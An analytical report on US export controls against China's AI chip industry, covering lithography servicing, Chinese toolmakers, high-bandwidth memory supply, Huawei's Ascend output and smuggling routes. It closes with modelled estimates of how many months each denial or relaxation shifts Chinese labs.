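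Even if Chinese fabs hired ASML's local engineers, they would lose software updates, remote help from ASML's headquarters, and the specialists ASML sends from the Netherlands for difficult repairs. The bill counts all of these as servicing.

Parts are the bigger problem. The laser that supplies a DUV machine's light wears out, and an engineer has to replace it. Replacements come from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. ChinaTalk says the bill is too vague to tell whether these companies could still deliver. The June version would fairly likely stop them from delivering to restricted fabs, because it applies a presumption of denial to anything with American content and directs officials to specifically consider DUV light sources, lasers and optics. The US government also has direct authority over what Cymer exports from California. But ChinaTalk expects the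 administration to enforce only the bare minimum.

A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply replacement lasers. Unauthorised vendors also sell copies of many parts, often based on leaked designs. Lenses and mirrors are harder to copy because they need extreme precision, but they last much longer than lasers. A fab could also keep some machines running with parts taken from other machines.

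A gradual decline is therefore more likely than a sudden stop. If the controls covered only engineers, Chinese fabs would probably lose some output and recover much of it. If the controls also covered parts, the machines would spend more time idle and align less accurately, so both output and yield would fall. If SMIC's advanced output halved from its late-2025 level and its defect density rose from 0.2 to 0.5, a million AI chips would take 31 percent of its wafers instead of 5 percent. SMIC could still make a million by cutting back on phone processors, but it could no longer make four million, which it could easily have done before.

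While memory remains scarce, a logic fab could lose half its output without delaying any AI chips. A servicing ban would therefore hurt China's AI developers most once they had enough memory to use many more logic dies, but it could come too late if China had its own DUV machines by then.

### What Chinese toolmakers can build

The original MATCH Act names ten Chinese toolmakers, which together make most kinds of machine a fab needs. For example, AMEC makes etching machines, Piotech makes deposition machines, and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) makes lithography machines. Their progress is very uneven.

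| Tool | What Chinese companies have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Etching and deposition | Machines at or near the level advanced chips require | Possibly speed, and enough machines to replace Tokyo Electron's quickly |
| Lasers for DUV machines | RSLaser as a possible supplier | Proof that its lasers can keep ASML's machines running |
| DUV immersion lithography | SMEE's SSA/800-10W; a rival machine on trial at SMIC | Confirmed use in volume production |
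| EUV lithography | A prototype | Working chips, probably until about 2030 or later |

The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing an immersion lithography machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company with links to Huawei's toolmaker SiCarrier. A fab normally needs a year or more to get a new lithography machine ready for production, so regular use before 2027 would be quick. The machine's alignment would matter as much as its resolution, because SMIC needs several passes per layer. A machine that works well for 28-nanometre chips could still waste most of the wafers at 7 nanometres.

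In December 2025 Reuters described a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to succeed in producing advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

Even after making a working chip, China would need years of development to reach volume production. ASML delivered its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, and the first phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. China can probably do it faster, because it knows the design works and has recruited people who helped build it. But it also needs mirrors, light sources and measuring instruments of a quality that very few companies can supply. SMIC will therefore probably depend on DUV for most or all of the next five years.

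### Do the controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster, as Stanciuc reports. He has an obvious interest in opposing limits, but the mechanism is plausible. A fab that can buy the world's best machines has little reason to try a worse Chinese one. Once it can't buy them, it buys from Chinese toolmakers instead, and its engineers help find and fix the faults.

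But Chinese governments wanted domestic tools long before the controls. SMEE dates from 2002. Beijing set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, and the Made in China 2025 plan made chips a priority a year later. The first American restriction on a Chinese chipmaker came in 2018. The fund's third round, which started in May 2024, put $2 billion into CXMT alone. Patel and colleagues believe China wants control over every layer of the technology, and would probably want it even if Washington lifted its restrictions.

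Selling machines to China can also help Chinese toolmakers, since Huawei buys foreign tools partly to copy them. SiCarrier, which does much of the copying, has raised $2.8 billion. Continued sales would reduce demand for Chinese machines, but they would also give Chinese toolmakers more foreign machines to study and let SMIC expand in the meantime.

The argument is strongest for etching and deposition, where Chinese machines are good enough that a few more large customers could make them competitive. ChinaTalk says the MATCH Act could speed up their adoption, but doubts that this is a good reason to oppose the bill. Extra motivation probably helps much less in lithography. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, and seven years of strong demand and ample state money have produced only a prototype.

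Controls on parts could slow China's toolmakers. Their machines still contain foreign valves, pumps, lasers and power supplies, and suppliers in countries without matching rules can sell them. Patel and colleagues cite VAT Group, a Swiss maker of vacuum equipment. The MATCH Act would treat every Chinese toolmaker as a restricted facility, so even a foreign-made part with a trace of American content would need a licence. Parts with no American content would remain available, so a strict rule would give suppliers a reason to remove that content.

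## How long will memory and stockpiles limit China's own AI chips?

Huawei's output is limited by its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), most of which has so far come from South Korea. Chinese companies bought this memory before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and the stockpile will probably run out this year.

### Why HBM is hard to make

HBM consists of stacked dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. An interposer, a sheet of silicon containing copper wiring, connects each stack to the logic die.

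Huawei sells its Ascend 950 in two versions with the same logic dies, so comparing them shows how much the memory matters. According to Epoch AI, the 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the cheaper memory found in phones, and reads 1.6 terabytes a second. The 950DT uses HBM and reads 4 terabytes a second. With the 50-billion-weight model from the earlier example, a single user would get up to 32 tokens a second from a 950PR and 80 from a 950DT. The 950PR is therefore well suited to processing requests but much worse at writing answers and reinforcement learning.

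To make a stack, a manufacturer grinds wafers down to tens of microns, etches vertical holes through them, fills the holes with copper and bonds the dies so their contacts line up. One bad layer can ruin the stack, so if each layer succeeds with probability p, a stack of n layers works with probability pⁿ.

Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) puts CXMT's yield on HBM3E, a recent generation of HBM, at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. If these were eight-layer stacks and all the losses came from individual layers, a 25 percent yield would mean that 84 percent of CXMT's layers succeed, compared with 96 percent of SK Hynix's. At the same success rates per layer, 12-layer stacks would lower CXMT's yield to 13 percent and SK Hynix's to 59 percent. This fits Epoch AI's view that CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing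 eight-layer stacks than 12-layer ones.

Logic dies are less scarce than HBM. In 2025 Patel and colleagues calculated that with unlimited HBM, Huawei could make over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026. That would require 10 million large dies. At the yields worked out in the previous section, making them would use about half of SMIC's forecast advanced capacity for the year if there were 0.2 defects per square centimetre, and nearly all of it if there were 0.3. Five million therefore looks optimistic, but Huawei doesn't have enough HBM for even a quarter of that number.

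China's government also seems to see memory as the bottleneck. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks in 2025, it asked Washington to relax the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) but did not ask for renewed access to TSMC or lithography machines.

### How Huawei built its two stockpiles

Huawei obtained its stock of logic dies by evading American export controls. In 2024 it bought about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million dies. Each Huawei 910C chip needs two, so this was enough for about 1.45 million chips at most. In September 2025 Patel's team expected the dies to run out by about June 2026. By then SMIC could make enough to replace them.

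Samsung's sales of HBM to China were legal at the time. It had failed to win much business from Western designers of AI chips, so it sold the memory to Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei. The restrictions had been publicly known for months before the Bureau of Industry and Security announced them on 2 December 2024, and companies then had until 31 December to comply fully. Samsung sold China 11.4 million stacks in all, 7 million of them in that last month. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the month's delay let China buy enough memory for 875,000 of them, more than the total number of Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025.

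Other suppliers brought the stockpile to about 13 million stacks, or 208 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes each. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had 45 million gigabytes left at the start of 2026, assuming it received 80 percent of the stockpile, or 166 million gigabytes. Its production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million, including memory lost when a package failed. The remaining memory would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, at 128 gigabytes each and with one package in five failing.

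The result is sensitive to Huawei's assumed share of the stockpile. If Huawei got 90 percent, it could make 410,000 more chips, but if it got 70 percent, it could make only 150,000 more. In any of these cases, the stockpile would barely last beyond 2026.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production from how many chips each source of memory could support. The split in H100-equivalents below is based on the chips' rated speeds, with a 950 counting as about half an H100 and a 910C, which has much more silicon, as about 0.8.

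| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Old stockpile | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese company | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is just under 4 percent of Nvidia's. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the figure reaches 6 percent.

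The total is more reliable than its parts because it matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends this year. The 950PR figure comes from a press report on Huawei's plans. The 910C figure is the 280,000 calculated above plus 150,000, because Epoch AI assumes smuggled memory went into some of the 910Cs made in 2025, which saved part of the stockpile.

The figure for Chinese HBM is probably too high. *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* (Mujtaba) reported that CXMT had delayed its HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, to the second half of 2026. In late October, Reuters reported that CXMT would begin limited production of HBM3E within two months. Epoch AI assumes that it takes five months to get from starting a wafer to finishing a chip, so hardly any of that memory can reach a chip this year. On 25 November, Downing (2026) wrote in *China's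 memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

Huawei calls the 950DT's memory its own design and hasn't disclosed who makes it. Some of the 240,000 chips, if they exist, may contain foreign memory. Without any of them, Huawei's output would fall to about 3.3 percent of Nvidia's.

### Smuggled memory

Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled HBM highly speculative. Epoch starts from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, which allegedly supplied China. It assumes that the excess revenue came from HBM sold at $15 a gigabyte and that 80 percent of this memory went to Huawei. Patel and colleagues believed this channel had closed by September 2025, after they exposed it.

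A newer route exists because the United States restricts HBM sold separately but judges a finished package by its processor. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by The Information about a smuggler whose company designs processors too weak to be useful in data centres. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Korean HBM to these processors and ship them to Hong Kong. Couriers carry the packages across the border in luggage and car boots, and workshops on the mainland heat them until the memory comes off, though many of the stacks crack or warp. The account shows that the route exists, but it depends on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, so it is unclear whether enough memory reaches China this way to make a difference.

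Prices are better evidence of scarcity. A Shenzhen broker said that one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year ago. If a unit is a 24-gigabyte stack, the new price is $167 a gigabyte, 11 times what Epoch AI assumes. At that price, the same money would buy far less memory, so the estimate of 80,000 chips could be too high unless there are large supply routes that nobody has noticed.

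According to Stan, Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM and told some that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Both Korean companies say they comply with the export rules.

Scarce memory has also made the chips much more expensive. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that the quoted price of a 950DT rose by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Four smuggled memory stacks at $4,000 each would make up more than two fifths of that price. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. If the 950DT costs $37,000, the B300 offers about six times as much.

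### How the 2025 forecast did

Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026. They expected foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips.

The forecast was right about the bottleneck but too low on Huawei's total output. The stockpile seems to have lasted longer than expected, and Huawei put lower-bandwidth memory into half its chips. The forecast discussed that option but treated such memory as unsuitable for leading models. Without the 950PR, Huawei's output is about 750,000 chips, which is within the forecast.

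Their counterfactual also gives a rough idea of how much the HBM controls have slowed China so far. Five million 910Cs would equal about 4 million H100-equivalents. Adding those to ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million at the end of 2025 would give China 1.8 times as much computing power as adding Huawei's 880,000. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, the difference amounts to about three months of growth. If SMIC's yields had limited Huawei to half of those five million chips, it would be a little over one month.

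### Through 2028 and beyond

Once the stockpile is gone, Huawei will depend on Chinese HBM and whatever it can smuggle. Epoch AI projects Chinese supply from SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM, and assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. In the table, Huawei's output includes only chips with Chinese HBM.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's wafers for HBM each month, at year end | 30,000 | 100,000 |
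| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 65% |
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in total output | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times |
| Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | About 120,000 | Just under 1 million |

Nvidia's advantages in memory supply and in computing power per gigabyte multiply, so their logarithms give each one's share of the total gap. Memory supply accounts for about four fifths of the gap in 2026 and about half in 2028. From then on, more memory alone would help Huawei less and less, because Nvidia would get much more computing power out of each gigabyte.

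Huawei's output of AI chips with Chinese HBM would grow about eightfold in two years but still be only about 1 percent of Nvidia's, which would also grow, to nearly 100 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia stays more than 20 times ahead across the full range of estimates. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text, Huawei's output would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's in 2028.

Huawei's total output could fall in 2027. If its production with Chinese HBM grows at a steady rate from 2026 to 2028, it will reach about 350,000 H100-equivalents in 2027, 230,000 more than in 2026. But losing the stockpile would reduce output by 340,000. To avoid a decline, Huawei would have to smuggle more HBM or make more 950PRs.

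Large-scale smuggling would help, but not enough to close the gap. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, its output would reach 11 percent of Nvidia's. The memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, which Epoch AI already considers implausible, and more than $400 billion at the Shenzhen broker's price.

For 2030, Epoch AI tries an optimistic scenario in which China makes 18 times as many wafers for HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is less than Nvidia is likely to make in 2026, but several times the total that Chinese labs could use at the end of 2025. The calculation is rough, partly because Huawei hasn't published specifications for the chips it will sell by 2030.

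### Other designers and the same memory

China has other AI chip designers besides Huawei. Cambricon's next flagship, the 690, does over 700 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has 196 gigabytes of HBM3, according to a brokerage report cited in 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*. Its computing speed is about 0.7 times that of an H100. The brokerage says mass production began in early 2026, though Cambricon hasn't formally launched the chip. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller company, has doubled its planned shipments to ByteDance this year to 100,000 chips and is handing over some it had meant to use itself, Reuters reports.

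Other Chinese chip designers add less to China's total than their sales suggest, because they need the same scarce memory as Huawei. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head are already testing CXMT's HBM3E, according to TrendForce. If the other designers use all the Chinese HBM that Epoch AI doesn't assign to Huawei, and get as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei does, all Chinese designers together, including Huawei, would produce about 1.5 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028.

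CXMT's expansion therefore matters more than any one designer's plans. Its total capacity grew from about 100,000 wafers a month at the start of 2024 to about 290,000 at the end of 2025, according to Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026). A lack of money is unlikely to slow CXMT down. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, expected its stock market listing to be the largest ever by a Chinese chip company.

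High prices for ordinary DRAM, however, give CXMT a reason not to shift production to HBM. Every wafer it moves to HBM is one it can't sell as ordinary memory, and most of the HBM it makes doesn't work. A purely commercial company might wait for better yields, but Beijing's pressure to replace Nvidia makes CXMT less likely to do so.

CXMT also needs foreign tools, and the rules for these are uneven. The table uses Epoch AI's list of tools for stacking chips and adds the bonders that Patel and colleagues mention.

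| Step | Suppliers | Restricted for China? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching vertical holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Only Lam's tools |
| Filling the holes with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu | Slightly |
| Cutting wafers into dies | Disco, Panasonic and others | No |
| Bonding with heat and pressure, for HBM3 | Hanmi | Yes |
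| Bonding copper directly to copper | Besi, EV Group | No |

Patel and colleagues think the ban on Hanmi's bonders does CXMT little harm, because it can run older machines more slowly at little extra cost. They consider the tools for making the vertical holes critical, and Japanese suppliers could still sell CXMT leading models in 2025. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are learning the same steps, so restricting CXMT alone would shift some of the work to them. Restricting sales of the hole-making tools to all of China would probably slow Chinese HBM more than any other control the US could still add, as long as Japan took part.

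### The case for faster growth

The best argument against these forecasts is that a frontier lab needs only one large cluster, not 4 percent of Nvidia's output. *GPU Nvidia уже необязательны* (Jin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek is preparing to buy 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a new data centre. They would equal about 81,000 H100s and cost at least $6 billion at the current price. If they ran as efficiently as H100s, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks.

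The order would take half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and more than half if Chinese HBM is late. So despite the shortage, China might still be able to give one favoured lab enough chips for a frontier model, but the other labs would have far fewer.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links 8,192 chips in a fast network, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. These counts overstate Huawei's advantage, because any two of Nvidia's 72 chips can communicate at full speed, whereas data crossing a SuperPoD passes through shared links that can get congested. The design suits models made of many small "experts", only a few of which handle each token, because the experts can be spread over many chips and the messages between them are tiny.

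But a larger cluster needs more memory. In September Huawei cut the planned size of its next SuperPoD from 15,488 chips to 4,096, according to 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026). Experts it cites blame production capacity and HBM. Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, admitted that the company couldn't even meet demand inside China. Huawei did bring the 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027. Each one will have 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is as much as three of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's model.

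Cheap electricity helps China use inefficient chips, but it saves little money. If a chip that costs $37,000 draws 2 kilowatts all year, including cooling, halving the price of electricity from 10 cents to 5 cents a kilowatt-hour would save about $900 a year. Plentiful power is more useful for getting a big data centre running quickly, provided China has the chips to put in it.

Better software could do more. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia rack produced nearly five times as many tokens per chip when it ran models with one program rather than another. Huawei's software has more room to improve than Nvidia's, and Chinese labs have good reason to help because they can't get enough Nvidia chips. If Huawei doubled what its chips achieve in practice, it would gain as much as it would from doubling its HBM supply, or about three months for a lab that used only Huawei's chips.

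Stacked logic will come too late to help before 2030, and it's much harder for AI chips than for phones. Huawei reports that its first stacked phone processor, out this year, has 54 percent more transistors per unit area. In an example from Epoch AI, about half of two-layer stacks of small phone dies would work, but at the same defect rate, only about 1 percent of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would.

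The same bonding technique might ease the memory shortage sooner. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in February 2027 Huawei will present a memory design with five bonded layers and twice as many data connections as HBM4, the newest standard. However, the design is still at the conference-paper stage, far from volume production.

The forecasts seem most likely to be wrong if ordinary HBM production expands faster than expected. Borecraft reports that CXMT planned to move about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM3, twice what Epoch AI assumes for the end of 2026. YMTC, which until now has made storage chips, is also moving into DRAM and is reportedly working on HBM. Huawei could stretch the supply further by putting less memory in each chip, as Nvidia is considering for future products. If CXMT reached 60,000 wafers a month one year early and raised its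 yield from 25 to 50 percent, China would have about four times as much HBM as Epoch AI's model implies at current yields. That would more than replace the stockpile in 2027.

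## Which denial costs the rival most time over one, three and five years?

If the United States tightened one control and left everything else as it stands in December 2026, ending distillation would probably delay Chinese labs the most in the first year, by about three months. After three years, cutting off foreign chips would delay them nearly as much as ending distillation. After five, a complete ban on chipmaking tools might delay them slightly more than either. If Washington lifted one control instead, the order would change, and removing the existing limits on chips would speed the labs up the most. These results are this reference's own calculation, which combines estimates from the earlier sections with several guesses, so the ranges matter more than the exact figures.

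### The starting point

Every case starts from the same projection of the computing power that Chinese companies can use. At the end of 2026 they have roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents of Chinese chips and 1.5 million of foreign chips that they bought legally or smuggled. ChinaTalk estimates that they also rent about a million abroad. The projection assumes that half of these rentals continue under the November rule on remote use, which brings the total to 3.8 million.

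Washington may enforce that rule more firmly than its earlier ones. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a forecast dated 2 December 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List on 23 November. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to take orders from chip designers that Washington hasn't approved.

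In the projection, Chinese factories make chips equivalent to 0.9 million H100s in 2027 and double their output every year, reaching 7.2 million in 2030. That is about half of Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations expects much less. It projects that Huawei's computing power will fall from 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2 percent in 2027, even on generous assumptions about how many chips Huawei can make.

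Foreign chips add another million H100-equivalents in 2027. Smuggling continues at its 2026 pace and supplies a little over half of these, while licensed H200s and new rentals supply the rest. After that, the amount added grows 1.5-fold each year, because Nvidia's chips have improved at about that rate since the H100.

| Millions of H100-equivalents | End of 2027 | End of 2029 | End of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
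| Owned or rented at the end of 2026 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Chinese chips made since then | 0.9 | 6.3 | 27.9 |
| Foreign chips obtained since then | 1.0 | 4.8 | 13.2 |
| Total | 5.7 | 14.9 | 44.9 |

The table ignores chips that wear out. The ban on selling high-bandwidth memory to China stays in place in every case.

### Tightening one control at a time

Even after this autumn's new defences, distillation probably still makes a Chinese lab's computing power go two to three times as far. The central case assumes a factor of two and the high case a factor of three. The low case assumes only 1.3, because some practitioners share Lambert's view that reinforcement learning matters much more than distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, takes this view.

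According to the same essay, Chinese labs probably distill mainly because it's cheaper and easier than hiring experts to write examples. A complete ban would therefore slow them less over time as they paid for their own data. In the central case, the loss falls from 2 to 1.7 after three years and 1.5 after five. In the low case it falls to 1.1 and then to zero, and in the high case labs never find a substitute.

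Ending chip sales, smuggling and rental would cut Chinese labs off from rented chips and all future foreign chips, but they would keep the chips they own. At the end of 2027 they would have 4.2 million H100-equivalents instead of 5.7 million, a 1.36-fold cut. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, the delay is ln 1.36 / ln 12 = 0.12 years, or 1.5 months. The low case assumes 0.5 million foreign chips that China would otherwise have obtained in 2027 and 0.25 million surviving rentals. The high case assumes 2 million and 1 million.

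A ban on tools and servicing would do almost nothing in the first year, because Chinese fabs have stockpiled machines and parts, and because memory limits AI chip output more than logic does. McGuire reports that China bought 90 of ASML's immersion lithography machines in 2024, about 70 percent of those sold, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

In the central case, the ban slows the growth of Chinese output from 2-fold a year to 1.4-fold, starting in 2028. Chinese factories would make 9.9 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2031 instead of 27.9 million. The total would fall from 44.9 million to 26.9 million, a 1.67-fold cut that delays China by 2.5 months. In the low case, output still grows 1.8-fold a year. In the high case, factories can't maintain their machines, and output drops to 0.7 million in 2027 and 0.45 million a year after that.

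The first table gives the resulting cuts in effective compute, and the second converts them into months.

| Cut in effective compute: central (low to high) | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| End distillation | 2.0 (1.3 to 3.0) | 1.7 (1.1 to 3.0) | 1.5 (1.0 to 3.0) |
| End chip sales, smuggling and rental | 1.36 (1.18 to 1.71) | 1.55 (1.27 to 2.09) | 1.44 (1.22 to 1.88) |
| End tool sales and servicing | 1.0 (1.0 to 1.04) | 1.19 (1.06 to 1.46) | 1.67 (1.21 to 2.30) |

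| Months lost: central (low to high) | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| End distillation | 3.3 (1.3 to 5.3) | 2.6 (0.5 to 5.3) | 2.0 (0 to 5.3) |
| End chip sales, smuggling and rental | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.6) | 2.1 (1.2 to 3.6) | 1.8 (1.0 to 3.0) |
| End tool sales and servicing | 0 (0 to 0.2) | 0.8 (0.3 to 1.8) | 2.5 (0.9 to 4.0) |

The only firm result is that denying chipmaking tools delays the rival least in the first year. Most of the other ranges overlap so much that the ranking by central estimate could easily be wrong, especially at five years, where the highest and lowest central estimates are less than a month apart.

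The comparison also assumes all three bans could succeed completely, which makes the ban on distillation look more effective than it would be. Officials can search a warehouse for servers, but distillation is harder to detect because a lab can collect a model's answers through thousands of ordinary-looking accounts.

### Lifting one control at a time

If the American developers dropped their new defences and their bans on Chinese customers, Chinese labs would regain what they have lost this autumn, which the central case puts at a factor of 1.5. Because this gain happens only once, it would save them two months whether measured over one, three or five years.

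If Washington lifted every limit on chips, the result would depend on how many chips Chinese companies bought. In the central case, they buy a tenth of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 and 2028 imply output of about 48 million H100-equivalents in 2027, so China would get 4.8 million. Buying that much computing power as B300s at $40,000 each would cost about $57 billion, which is a lot even for Alibaba and ByteDance. In the projection, Nvidia's output grows 1.5-fold a year after 2028.

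The high case doubles China's share to a fifth. That is closer to IFP's modelling of B30A sales.

The low case is 3 percent, because Beijing might keep rejecting Nvidia's chips. AI Central describes contradictory rules on the H200. Washington required the chips to stay inside China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad.

Lifting the tool controls would again do nothing for a year, since a fab has to order machines, install them and get its yields up. Better tools for memory and etching would help first, and EUV later. In the central case, Chinese output is 1.3 times the baseline in 2028, twice in 2029 and four times in 2031. By 2031 it reaches twice the baseline in the low case and eight times in the high case.

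| Months gained: central (low to high) | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift limits on model access | 2.0 (0.5 to 3.3) | 2.0 (0.5 to 3.3) | 2.0 (0.5 to 3.3) |
| Lift limits on chips | 2.7 (0.7 to 4.6) | 4.8 (1.3 to 7.5) | 4.7 (1.2 to 7.3) |
| Lift limits on tools | 0 | 1.2 (0.2 to 2.1) | 4.2 (1.7 to 7.0) |

In this table, chip controls delay China the most at every horizon, though tool controls delay it nearly as much by the fifth year. Chip controls rank first because the existing limits already keep out most of the chips China would buy. Stopping the remaining leaks removes 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the first year, while opening the market would add over 4 million. Officials deciding where to spend additional enforcement money should therefore use a different table from those deciding which control to trade away in a negotiation.

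### What the order depends on

The assumed growth in effective compute can't change the order of the delays, because it lengthens or shortens them all by the same proportion. The assumed rate of 12-fold a year is based on the largest training runs growing fourfold a year, but China's stock of chips grows only about 1.6-fold a year in the projection. Labs can make up the difference for a while by giving a bigger share of their chips to one run, but not for five years. If effective compute grew only 5-fold a year, every delay would be about one and a half times as long.

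According to AgentWiki, which summarises an analysis by the newsletter Exponential View, Chinese labs had about as much computing power for training at the end of 2025 as American labs had in mid-2023. AgentWiki calls this an 18-month gap, but the dates are 30 months apart. By either figure, Chinese labs were much less far behind in their models than in computing power. The formula may therefore overstate how long a chip shortage delays a rival, at least one that can copy the leader.

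The first-year ranking of the denials depends mainly on distillation. If ending distillation would set labs back by less than a factor of 1.36, cutting off chips would set them back more. Nobody has measured this effect on a large model, and the low estimate is below 1.36.

It also depends on which chips frontier labs train with. The calculation counts every chip in China, but labs prefer Nvidia's for training. A lab that used only Nvidia chips would draw on a national pool of 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, or 1.5 million if Washington cut off foreign chips. Halving the pool would set the lab back 3.3 months, as much as ending distillation would. This probably overstates the delay for most labs, which can move some of their work to Huawei chips, but it may be about right for one that has just rented a large cluster in Malaysia.

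Over five years, the most important unknown is how fast Chinese chipmaking grows. If output grows 1.4-fold a year even without new tool controls, cutting off foreign chips sets China back 3.4 months by 2031. If output grows 2.5-fold a year, reaching 14 million H100-equivalents in 2030, the delay is only one month, because China has more of its own chips to use instead.

### How published judgements compare

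Rhodium Group's forecast is the closest thing to an independent check. It compares the computing power in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, and tests two policies. In one, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. In the other, it stops remote use and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| Rhodium's forecast of the American advantage | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chipmaking | 2030, strong Chinese chipmaking |
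|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |
| Months between the two, at 12-fold growth | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.5 |

The last row is converted from Rhodium's ratios and doesn't appear in the forecast. It is somewhat higher than the central estimates above, which makes sense because Rhodium's looser policy is more generous to China than the rules now in force. In the forecast, too, Chinese chip production becomes the dominant variable by the end of the decade. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies.

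Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes a much bigger claim. In its first scenario, Washington closes the loopholes on chips and tools and curbs distillation, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead still growing. In its second, Washington does none of this and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The paper doesn't show how Anthropic arrived at either figure, and the company would benefit commercially from the first scenario.

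The central estimates fall short of Anthropic's range. If the delays simply add up, all three denials together delay the rival by about 5 months by the end of 2028. Adding the present lag of three to six months gives a total of 8 to 11 months. With the high estimates, the total would be about 12 to 15 months, so the bottom of Anthropic's range is possible. A 24-month lead, the top of the range, would require at least 18 more months of delay, which means cutting effective compute more than 40-fold. No combination of controls in the tables comes close to that, so something else would have to widen the gap. Anthropic suggests AI research itself, since the paper argues that a lead in chips turns into a lead in methods.

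In February, when Anthropic made its first accusations of distillation, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that fully restricting distillation looked almost impossible and that restricting chip sales "would be far more impactful". The second table supports him on the controls as a whole. His ranking is less clearly right for the next step, because he was comparing distillation with chip sales in general, not with the smuggling and rental that remain. He also doubted that anyone could easily measure distillation's effect as a time gap, and the wide range for distillation suggests he had a point.

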